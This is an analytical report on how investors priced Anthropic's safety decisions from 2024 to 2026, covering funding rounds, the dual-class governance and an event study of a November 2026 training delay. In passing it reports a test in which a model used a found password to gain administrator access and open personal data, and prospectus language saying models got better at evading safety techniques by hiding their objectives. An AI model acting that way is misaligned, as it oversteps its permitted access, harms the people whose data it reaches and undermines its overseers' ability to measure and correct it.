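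Even then, safety was only one reason for doubt. Adam Fisher, a partner at Bessemer Venture Partners, took part in the firm's 2024 discussions about investing in Anthropic. In an interview for Globes' *הישראלי שהשקיע בהנפקה ההיסטורית*, he recalled that Anthropic had about a tenth of OpenAI's revenue and growing losses. Bessemer's partners also worried that competing models would end up much the same, but the firm still invested. A fund that declined could have had the same commercial doubts and used "too focused on safety" as a convenient summary of them.

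By 2026 no venture firm owned more than 2% of Anthropic. The company had told investors it wanted to keep each of them below that level so that none would have too much control. This made it harder for any one fund to pressure Anthropic by threatening to leave.

### The promise to pause

On February 24, three days before Trump's order, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that a developer that stops alone lets less careful rivals set the pace of development.

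Anthropic had raised the Series G before the policy was published, so the policy is unlikely to have attracted that money. But Rao told the court two weeks later that the company could not train its next generation of models without new investment, and that investors supply capital "because they believe Anthropic’s models will remain at or near the frontier".

If Rao is right, a long pause could have cut off Anthropic's funding, so its old promise exposed investors to a risk that the new policy reduced. Investors therefore had reason to welcome the revision, but this does not show that any of them asked for it. Executives who feared losing to OpenAI had enough reason to change the policy themselves.

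### Withholding Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its most capable model, Mythos, to the general public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was limiting access to about 40 organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, for defensive security work. Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reports that Anthropic added about 150 more in June. Anthropic launched new Mythos and Fable models later that month.

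Anthropic held Mythos, its best product, back from most of its customers for about two months. This must have cost it some sales, but perhaps not many. Anthropic was short of computing capacity and growing quickly, so it could use the chips that would have run Mythos to serve customers of its other models. Its revenue run rate rose from $30 billion in April to $47 billion in May without a general release of Mythos.

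Withholding a model also draws attention to its capabilities. Leodex reports that the first organizations to use Mythos found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities. An investor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had a large technical lead and would soon sell a safer version at a high price. The valuation would then rise on news of the restriction, even if investors would have preferred an immediate release.

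Demand for Anthropic's shares did not collapse. *Anthropic's Warning to "Investors"*, an article in the financial newsletter OnlyCFO, claimed in May that private trades implied a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up 40% in 24 days. It gives no source for these figures. Such trades often involve small numbers of scarce shares, so the valuation probably overstates what a large investor would have paid.

Investors also had to consider interruptions that Anthropic did not choose. In June the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that he expected a quick settlement, then another standoff about six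 weeks later.

A fund might accept a company's decision to hold back a dangerous model for two months but still want a discount for the risk that a government will suddenly block its products. The Pentagon dispute involved both a company's safety decision and government action, because the government punished Anthropic over limits the company had chosen. An investor who worried about the dispute may have had no objection to the limits.

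### What the Series H could hide

Anthropic's next financing after all three decisions was the Series H in May. The company sought $30 billion and raised $65 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Surpasses OpenAI With $965 Bn Valuation After Latest Fundraise*. Cloud companies had promised $15 billion of that earlier, but the other $50 billion still exceeded the target. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation was two and a half times its February valuation.

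Verdict's *Anthropic raises $65bn in Series H round, reaching $965bn valuation* reports that ICONIQ, one of the firms that had looked for a way out of the Pentagon dispute in March, co-led the round. General Catalyst, another venture firm, made the largest single investment in its history. Its chief executive, Hemant Taneja, said the firm had first invested in 2025 because of "the tech and the soul", according to Deccan Herald's *Anthropic raises $65 billion, valuation nears trillion-dollar*. He did not explain what he meant by "soul", but the remark is more sympathetic to a company's mission than most investors' statements are.

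These investors bought while the dispute was still unresolved. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September. Rao had warned in March of a vicious circle in which customers and investors each leave because the other group is nervous. The Series H is strong evidence that this had not happened by May.

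It is much weaker evidence that the dispute cost Anthropic nothing. Suppose the dispute reduced its annual revenue by $3 billion, which would fit Rao's "multiple billions". Investors in the Series H paid about 21 times revenue, so the loss would have lowered the valuation by

$3 billion × 21 = $63 billion

or about 6% of what the company would otherwise have been worth. That would be a very large penalty for refusing a contract worth at most $200 million. But Anthropic's run rate was growing by roughly $2.5 billion a week that spring, so little more than a week of growth would have covered it up.

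Investors could also have penalized Anthropic by paying less for each dollar of revenue. They valued it at 27 times revenue in February and 21 times in May. At February's multiple, it would have been worth almost $1.3 trillion in May, about $310 billion more than it was. The gap is not a reliable estimate of what the Pentagon dispute cost Anthropic, because investors may have agreed on the price before the latest growth, and multiples often fall as companies get bigger. But the gap could easily include a penalty of $50 billion or $100 billion.

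Investors who thought Anthropic was too stubborn, like those who disliked the Trust, could stay out of the Series H and let others set the price. Their objections matter more when money is scarce and a company has to accept terms from investors it would otherwise have turned away.

### The calls to slow down

Money was somewhat scarcer that autumn. In September Amodei called for the AI industry to slow its development, and Altman agreed. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that their pledges worried some of the startups that buy from their companies. A startup that builds its product on Claude or ChatGPT may be counting on next year's model to do things the current one can't.

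The startups' worry could affect investors in two ways. Customers who expect slower progress may sign smaller contracts or try other suppliers, which would reduce the developer's revenue. Many venture firms also own shares in both a developer and the startups that depend on it, so a slowdown could lower the value of both investments. Hornstein wrote that the effect on the two companies' planned stock market listings was unclear.

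A call for all developers to slow down should worry investors less than a pause by one company, because customers have less reason to switch to a rival that is also slowing down. Investors may also have doubted that a general slowdown would happen. For either reason, they could have supported or ignored Amodei's proposal without expecting to lose much.

Anthropic's next financing was its listing in November. By then, some investors were valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from earlier expectations of roughly $2 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Anthropic initially offered its shares at $70 to $78 (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) and then sold them at $83. Buyers evidently still wanted the shares two months after the chief executive called for slower progress, although they might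 have paid more if he had not.

### OpenAI's pauses and a smaller round

OpenAI paused its biggest training run in the summer and halted training of its most capable models again in September. Late that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of safety concerns. OpenAI later launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper but less capable model.

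In the same week as the report about Astra, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Two investors later said OpenAI had at first hoped for a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By late October the valuation under discussion was $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO*. OpenAI also cut its fundraising target to between $15 billion and $20 billion.

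OpenAI had received $11 billion by November 6 from investors including Coatue and T. Rowe Price, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* put the total at $15 billion the following week. That was half of what OpenAI had originally wanted, at a valuation about 11% below the one Bloomberg had reported.

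Other explanations for the smaller target are at least as plausible as a penalty for the pauses, although the timing fits a penalty. Nairametrics attributes the smaller target to growing doubts about whether the industry's enormous infrastructure spending was sustainable. Investors had reason to share those doubts because OpenAI's own accounts showed an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, excluding stock-based pay, on revenue of about $10 billion. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing, so new investors would have to wait longer to sell.

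Expectations for Anthropic's valuation fell by about 25% that autumn, from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI's fell by 11% to 17%, depending on the starting figure. If investors had mainly been punishing OpenAI for shelving Astra, its valuation should have fallen further than Anthropic's. The comparison is weak, however, because Anthropic had also called for a slowdown, and the $2 trillion was an outside expectation that may never have been realistic. Fear of a slowdown could also have lowered the value of every AI company at once, which a comparison of two of them would not show.

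Revenue growth also makes OpenAI's case harder to interpret. Its revenue rose by about 50% between the second and third quarters, while its valuation rose by 47% between March and November. Investors unhappy about the pauses could have paid less per dollar of revenue and still valued the company much more highly than before. Even if they disliked its safety decisions, they invested another $15 billion just after OpenAI canceled its next flagship model.

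## What did Anthropic tell public investors about safety, and what power did it give them?

Private investors can question a company's executives before they buy, but outsiders rarely hear the answers. A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish a prospectus. Anthropic's, published on October 26, 2026, is probably the best evidence so far of what a frontier AI developer thinks ordinary shareholders need to know about safety.

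Companies write a prospectus partly to attract buyers and partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Buyers who lose money can sue if the company left out an important risk, so its lawyers have a reason to include almost everything. A warning is therefore weak evidence that the executives are worried. Even so, Anthropic's warnings were unusually long. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that they filled 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, which listed in June.

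### Safety as a selling point and as a cost

Anthropic told investors that safety makes it a better business. In the September draft of the prospectus, quoted by The Straits Times, it listed as one of its main advantages a culture "where frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing". However, it also described several trade-offs between the two.

In the clearest example, Anthropic delayed a new model's initial training by more than a month and used the time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

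Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic raises $81B in record IPO, eclipsing SpaceX debut*. If a delay pushed all growth at that pace back by a month, Anthropic would earn roughly $0.8 billion less for each month it stayed behind schedule. The real cost was probably much lower, because models already on sale produce some of the growth and the engineers may have made up part of the lost time.

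Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn from rewards. Four of its models had reached external computer systems during tests because a testing partner had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access and opened someone's personal data.

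Anthropic said it had decided against "commercially attractive offerings, such as image and video generation models" so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. Giving up that potential revenue was a real sacrifice, but it is hard to know how much of it to credit to safety, because Anthropic was short of computing power and earned most of its money from businesses. It might have skipped video generators anyway.

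Anthropic gave a broader warning that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Companies usually defend unprofitable spending by claiming that it will eventually pay off. By including the long term, Anthropic reserved the right to spend more on safety than the fire-prevention rule would recommend even to an investor who could wait forever. The wording may also just reflect a careful lawyer's wish to cover every period.

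Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", even if Anthropic's own models had not caused it. This risk, the industry-wide disaster from the earlier example, gives Anthropic's shareholders a financial reason to want its rivals to be safer. Anthropic's own safety limits had also led to a dispute with the Pentagon, which it told investors could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, according to Nolan.

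### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Mowshowitz thinks so. He complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment as a routine problem.

Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and wrote that people inside the company shared this concern. It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure their alignment. According to Hindustan Times, the public version also contained more risk disclosures than the draft Reuters had seen earlier. This suggests that Anthropic did not tone the document down for the public, although regulators often ask companies to add warnings.

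Mowshowitz's case is stronger on how likely the danger is. The word "could" covers both a one-in-a-million chance and the 10% to 25% chance that Amodei has given of AI destroying humanity. Because extinction risk barely shows in one company's price, giving a probability might not have changed what buyers paid, but it would have shown them how the chief executive saw his own industry.

At least one existing investor played down the warnings. Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners told CNBC in September that "people are just reacting to a draft", according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. He also praised Anthropic for its "unique set of disclosures", so he evidently did not think the company needed to apologize for discussing the risks. His reaction is unsurprising, since Bessemer stood to gain from a successful listing.

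Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety. He notes that the prospectus commits Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside the company, but postpones the rest of Amodei's proposed slowdown until the whole industry agrees. He describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

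These statements should reassure investors who fear that Anthropic will give up revenue on principle, but they should worry people who fear AI, since many alignment researchers consider self-improving AI the most dangerous kind of progress. Anthropic can point to the training delay and its restrictions on Mythos as evidence that it does bear costs alone. It still limits the newest version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted organizations, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). But the training delay was temporary, and neither measure stopped Anthropic's revenue from growing about twelvefold in a year.

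In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects instead that the harms in the prospectus appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. With the charity Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. One entry concerns a doctor whose skills eroded because she relied too heavily on an algorithm. Chakravorti found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of skills.

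Anthropic did discuss some harms to the public, including the possibility that AI will concentrate wealth and power. But US law requires a prospectus to inform potential investors, so Chakravorti's complaint is partly with the law. Limited liability makes the omission worse. In the earlier example, an AI disaster did $5 trillion of damage and bankrupted a company worth $1 trillion. A complete and honest prospectus could warn shareholders about their $1 trillion loss without mentioning the other $4 trillion of damage.

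Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" disclosing, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Anthropic already has to report periodically on its public benefit, but he thinks its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. The statement would be more useful to outsiders than another list of risks, but investors have little reason to ask for it unless they expect to pay for the harm.

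### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only two of them carry a share of the company's profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Strategic investors | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
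| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |

The public bought Class A shares. Class N shares are the same except that they don't vote, and they generally convert to Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO* reports that Amazon owns about 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%. Together they would have been a powerful bloc if they had held ordinary voting shares.

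The other three classes separate control from ownership. The Long-Term Benefit Trust uses its Class T share to choose four of the seven directors. Holders of Class A and Class F shares elect the other three. They also vote together on shareholder proposals, where the founders' 50.1% is again enough to win, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

The founders hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general votes, however many new shares Anthropic sells. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of the seven can normally decide. If they can't reach a majority, Founder LLC generally divides its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Public shareholders could therefore decide an issue that split the founders evenly, for example after one of them had left.

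The founders also own ordinary shares. After the listing, each was due to have about 3.2% of Class A, which carries another 1.6% of the general votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote together, they have

50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) = 61.3%

of the general votes, although they own only about 13% of the company. Everyone else combined has less than 39%.

### What could a shareholder who opposed safety spending do?

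Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that Anthropic told buyers they could not swing a vote "regardless of how they vote". Suppose a fund that thinks Anthropic wastes money on alignment research bought all 980 million shares in the listing, for $81.3 billion. It would have between 6% and 7% of the general votes, based on the roughly 7.6 billion Class A shares that the founders' percentages imply. If the fund proposed a limit on safety spending, the founders could defeat it even if every other outside shareholder supported it.

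A takeover would also fail without the founders' help. In the earlier example of amoral drift, a bidder bought the company, canceled its alignment program and made a profit. At Anthropic, a bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general votes, and the Trust would still choose most of the board.

Founders who sell too many of their shares can lose their place in Founder LLC. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F share disappears. Even then, the Trust can keep its power over the board. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile shareholder could replace only some of them at each election.

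The fund could sue, since shareholders with at least $2 million of stock, about 24,000 shares at the offer price, can challenge how the directors balance profit and mission. But the legal test is easy for directors to meet, and Anthropic had warned buyers that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. A shareholder who bought after reading that warning would get little sympathy for complaining that Anthropic had done so.

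Investors who sold their shares would put some pressure on Anthropic, though probably not quickly, because the listing added roughly $100 billion to its already large cash reserves. A lower share price would matter sooner to employees, who own stock, and to the founders. At the first day's closing price, each founder's holding was worth about $23 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, so a lower price would reduce both their donations and the more than $4 billion each would keep.

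The fund's best hope may therefore be to win over Anthropic's founders and employees, who together can overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz. At OpenAI in 2023, investors without a vote got the result they wanted, largely because employees threatened to leave. A long fall in Anthropic's share price could give its employees a similar reason to object to expensive safety decisions.

A shareholder who wanted more safety spending would be just as powerless. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik argues in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* that public shareholders have "zero voice" and must trust seven founders to do the right thing for humanity. He compares Anthropic's stated purpose to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", which he thinks gave way to commercial impulses.

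"Zero voice" is only a slight exaggeration. Anthropic replies in the prospectus that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but this asks investors to trust the founders without giving them a way to withdraw that trust. The Trust is a more substantial answer. It can't dismiss Amodei itself, but it can replace a majority of the directors, who can dismiss him. Hiltzik finds it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders no longer cared enough about safety. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders could win that dispute with the employees' support. The structure therefore protects safety spending from shareholders much better than from the founders.

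Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker, for the danger that a company's mission guardians will override its investors. According to Fortune (2026), only three for-profit companies have ever given guardians such power. One "ended in spectacular failure", and another, OpenAI, had its own crisis in 2023. With so few cases, investors had little basis for calculating what discount to demand from Anthropic.

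### The pitch and the price

On November 10 Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Three days later Amodei spoke at an event hosted by JPMorgan, one of the banks selling the shares. According to The Standard, he told the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, that "we're very paranoid" about safety. He said this concern had led Anthropic to choose business customers and coding tools over consumer chatbots, because serving businesses was "synergistic with our focus on safety".

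In May, none of the four lead investors in the Series H used the word "safety" in their published statements. Amodei evidently thought he could use it with potential shareholders without scaring them away, but he described safety as a reason for a very profitable choice of customers. That argument supports making reliable products, but it gives investors no particular reason to want research on systems that nobody sells yet.

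He also said that he spends 40% to 50% of his time on talent and culture, and that Anthropic turns away gifted candidates who don't fit because "we don't want people who aren't oriented towards the public benefit." For investors, this was a claim about the quality of the staff. The hiring policy also matters for control, because employees chosen this way may be less likely to join a shareholder revolt against safety spending.

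Investors reportedly ordered six to seven times as many shares as Anthropic had offered. The company increased the offering to 980 million shares and sold them on November 18 for $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, the most in any stock market listing. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar awards.

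The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, up 17% from the offer price, while the Nasdaq Composite fell by more than 2%. Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day* quotes Amodei as saying the money "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". At the closing price, the shares sold in the offering would have raised almost $14 billion more.

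Investors were willing to buy Anthropic shares on these terms, but this doesn't show that they preferred them, because nobody could buy shares in the same company without the Trust or the founders' special share. If investors would have paid $90 a share for that version, the governance would have cost Anthropic $7 a share, or nearly $7 billion in total, and the listing would still have broken the record. Large orders don't show a preference either, because investors who expect to receive only a fraction of what they request often ask for more than they want.

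Buyers had plenty of reasons unrelated to safety to want the shares. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, and the listing gave ordinary investors their first chance to buy shares in a stand-alone frontier developer. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management said after the first day of trading that investors "still want the exposure" to AI, according to Asianet Newsable. An investor who wanted that exposure might have seen the governance as a nuisance or a safeguard, or might not have read about it at all.

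The private sale suggests that investors placed almost no value on a Class A vote, as one would expect when it can't change the result. The seven technology companies agreed to buy non-voting stock at the same price the public paid for Class A, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. The comparison isn't perfect, because several of these companies also do business with Anthropic and their shares can gain votes when they sell them. It also can't show what investors would have paid for real control over safety spending, since Anthropic didn't offer them any.

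## How have share prices reacted to safety delays and safety incidents?

A listed company's share price changes throughout the trading day, so it is possible to see how it moves in the hours after a safety decision. Private companies are revalued only every few months, and each valuation reflects everything that has happened since the last. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's seventh day of trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares rose 15.9%.

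That looks like an enormous reward for caution, but other causes probably explain most of it.

### How an event study works

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much a piece of news changed a share price. They first work out how the share normally moves with the market, usually from 100 or more earlier trading days. They then subtract this expected return from the share's actual return on the day of the news. The remainder is the abnormal return:

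abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

where R is the share's return, Rₘ is the market's return, α is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move, and β is how many percent the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%.

Suppose a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. The market rises 2% on the day the company announces a safety delay, so the share should rise 3%. If it rises 5% instead, the abnormal return is 2%.

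The last step is to check whether 2% is unusual for this share. If the share's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 1.5%, an abnormal return of at least 2% in either direction happens on nearly one day in five, so the rise could easily be chance. If the standard deviation is only 0.5%, a move that large hardly ever happens by chance.

An event study works best when the news is a surprise, because the price already reflects whatever investors expected. It also assumes that nothing else important happened to the company that day, because the method can't separate the effects of two events.

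### The announcement on November 30

Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the initial stage of training, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

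Investors were reacting to a larger safety effort and a political proposal as well as the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In the same essay, Amodei asked for laws that would require independent testing and slow the whole industry.

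*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) first appeared at 9:07 a.m. New York time, 23 minutes before the market opened. Anthropic's shares had closed at $91.88 on Friday and opened on Monday at $96.71, up 5.3%, according to AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investing site. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, put the early rise at roughly 7%. By 11:30 a.m. the price was $99.73, up 8.5%, according to The Korea Times' *Wall St rises as AI rebound continues, though November losses loom* (2026). The shares closed that day at $106.45.

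So only a third of the day's gain had come by the opening trade, and almost half came after 11:30. Investors normally react faster to such a prominent announcement, but they may have taken longer this time because Amodei's essay ran to more than 4,000 words and the shares had been listed for less than two weeks. Later on Monday, Altman and Greg Brockman also published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz. Investors may have concluded that Anthropic would lose fewer customers if its main rival was slowing down too. But the late gains may also have had causes unrelated to safety.

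### Was the rise unusual?

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, rose 1.45% that day, according to AskTraders' *Nasdaq Gains on Monday but Wall Street Ends November Lower*. If Anthropic normally moves one for one with the Nasdaq (α = 0 and β = 1), its abnormal return was

15.9% − 1.45% = 14.4%

With a β of 3, it would still be 11.5%. But nobody can estimate Anthropic's β reliably from six earlier trading days, and the stock did not move consistently with the market on those days. On November 23, Anthropic fell even though the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 had their biggest gains since April 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. On November 24, it dropped 6.6% while the Nasdaq Composite lost 1.4%, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026).

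| Date | Closing price | Daily change | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19 | $97.17 | +17.1% from the offer price | First day of trading |
| November 20 | About $88.90 | −8.5% | Selloff in AI shares |
| November 23 | About $87.70 | −1.4% | Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as chief executive |
| November 24 | About $81.90 | −6.6% | Selloff in AI shares |
| November 25 | $82.79 | +1.1% | Lowest price yet, $73.85, during the day |
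| November 27 | $91.88 | +11.0% | AI shares recover |
| November 30 | $106.45 | +15.9% | Training delay, index funds buy |
| December 1 | $110.76 | +4.0% | Report on Anthropic's encryption research |
| December 2 | $111.78 | +0.9% | Anthropic backs new encryption standards |
| December 3 | $121.04 | +8.3% | Record high |

The five daily changes between the first close and the announcement give a rough idea of how much the shares normally move. The standard deviation of those changes around zero is 6.9%. With so few observations, a move would have to be about 2.6 times that, or nearly 18%, to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. Neither the 15.9% rise nor the 14.4% abnormal return is that large. Adding the three days after the announcement lowers the threshold to just under 15%, so the result is borderline at best.

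Anthropic's rise looks smaller when compared with other AI companies instead of the whole market. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, gained nearly 9% on the same day, and its competitor Nebius gained 6.6%, according to UA.News' *Alphabet shares lead Wall Street gains*. Anthropic gained about 7 percentage points more than CoreWeave. These companies may be better benchmarks than the Nasdaq because investors worried about AI spending tend to sell and buy them back together. However, news about Anthropic could also affect its peers, which makes them imperfect benchmarks.

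### What else pushed the shares up

AI shares were already recovering when Amodei published his essay. South Korea's main index, which is full of chipmakers, rose 6.2% on Monday and Japan's Nikkei rose 2.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks See Further Upside As Tech Sector Extends Recovery* (2026). Both markets closed hours before the announcement. Anthropic had gained 11% on Friday, with no delay to explain it.

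Index funds that track MSCI's global indexes also had to buy the shares on Monday, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to those indexes at the close of trading. They would buy at Monday's closing price, according to extraETF's *Anthropic-Börsengang* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* reports an estimate by the German bank Berenberg that funds tracking all the major indexes could buy more than $19 billion of the shares in the first month. Only about 6% of Anthropic's shares were available to trade, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle*, so purchases of that size could move the price a lot.

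However, investors knew about MSCI's addition in advance. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported it right after the first day of trading, and hedge funds often buy shares early to sell to index funds later. Some of the effect should therefore have appeared in the price before November 30. The funds that track MSCI's indexes also account for only part of Berenberg's $19 billion, while investors traded close to $40 billion of Anthropic shares that Monday. Index buying may explain some of the late rise, but probably not all of it.

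Rumors about Anthropic could also have mattered. Over the weekend, people in the industry said the company had made a major breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reports that Anthropic had not confirmed this and that some experts thought the claims were exaggerated. AktienCheck, citing Reuters, says the company's expected notice concerned post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, rather than a common method in use today. An investor who believed even part of the rumor might have bought the shares because Anthropic's models seemed more advanced than previously thought.

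Revenue forecasts are a weaker explanation. *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated MarketBeat report, says that Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, estimated that Anthropic's revenue run rate could approach $89.1 billion by December. The run rate had grown by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion. Pu's estimate therefore implies that growth had slowed, so it doesn't readily explain why the company's value rose by a sixth.

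### How much could the delay be worth?

Anthropic's market value rose by about $190 billion on Monday, to almost $1.42 trillion, according to Investing.com figures cited by AktienCheck. The gain was about $170 billion after adjusting for the Nasdaq's rise and about $85 billion after adjusting for CoreWeave's.

Even $85 billion is far more than the fire-prevention rule can explain. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.2 trillion before the announcement, so the delay would have had to cut the company's chance of ruin by 7 percentage points to be worth $85 billion to shareholders, and by more once they subtracted its cost. Very few investors can have believed that six weeks and 100 extra staff would do this. If the delay itself raised Anthropic's value by tens of billions of dollars, it must have been for some other reason.

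One possible explanation is political. The Democrats had just won control of both chambers of Congress (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing. A company that voluntarily delays a model may face less hostility from regulators, and the rules Amodei proposed would also bind its competitors. That would be a real financial reward for a safety decision, but it would go to whatever safety work politicians noticed.

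Investors may also have bought shares because they took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. Anthropic had said in February that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Its willingness to wait six weeks may have suggested that executives, who knew what the unreleased models could do, thought they had time to spare.

Investors may instead have liked that Anthropic would spend less on training for a while. Share prices had fallen in November largely because investors worried that AI companies were spending too much on computing for too little return. Anthropic could also use the chips that would have trained the new model to serve paying customers in the meantime.

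A penalty would be just as hard to see in the share price. At October's pace of growth, staying six weeks behind for a whole year would cost Anthropic about $14 billion of revenue. That is a little over 1% of its market value, and the shares often moved several times that much in a day.

The true loss was probably smaller still, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models and customers could not have used the next one for months even without the delay. Investors also knew about the earlier delay described in the prospectus and Amodei's September call to slow down, so anyone who found such delays unacceptable had good reason not to buy the shares.

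### What analysts said

AktienCheck published three articles that explained the jump in different ways. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* said the market had rewarded the announcement, but also listed the encryption reports, the revenue speculation and the MSCI addition as causes. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) suggested that putting safety ahead of speed makes a company look better placed with regulators, but conceded that outsiders cannot know what made the difference. *Anthropic Aktie* attributed the jump to the recovery in AI shares, and its editors knew of no company news that could have caused it.

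The last explanation is plainly incomplete, but professional reporters also treated the delay as a side issue. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*, a Reuters report on the day's trading, mentions Anthropic's rise but not the delay. MarketBeat's automated summary listed the delay as negative because it could postpone progress in a fast-moving market, and listed the revenue estimate and MSCI's decision as positive.

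Wedbush began covering Anthropic on November 24 with a price target of $120, and it repeated that target and its favorable rating the day after the announcement, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Reaches New 1-Year High*. Wedbush evidently didn't think a six-week delay changed what the company was worth, which fits the view that investors tolerated the delay. However, Wedbush is only one firm, and analysts are often slow to revise a target they set a week earlier.

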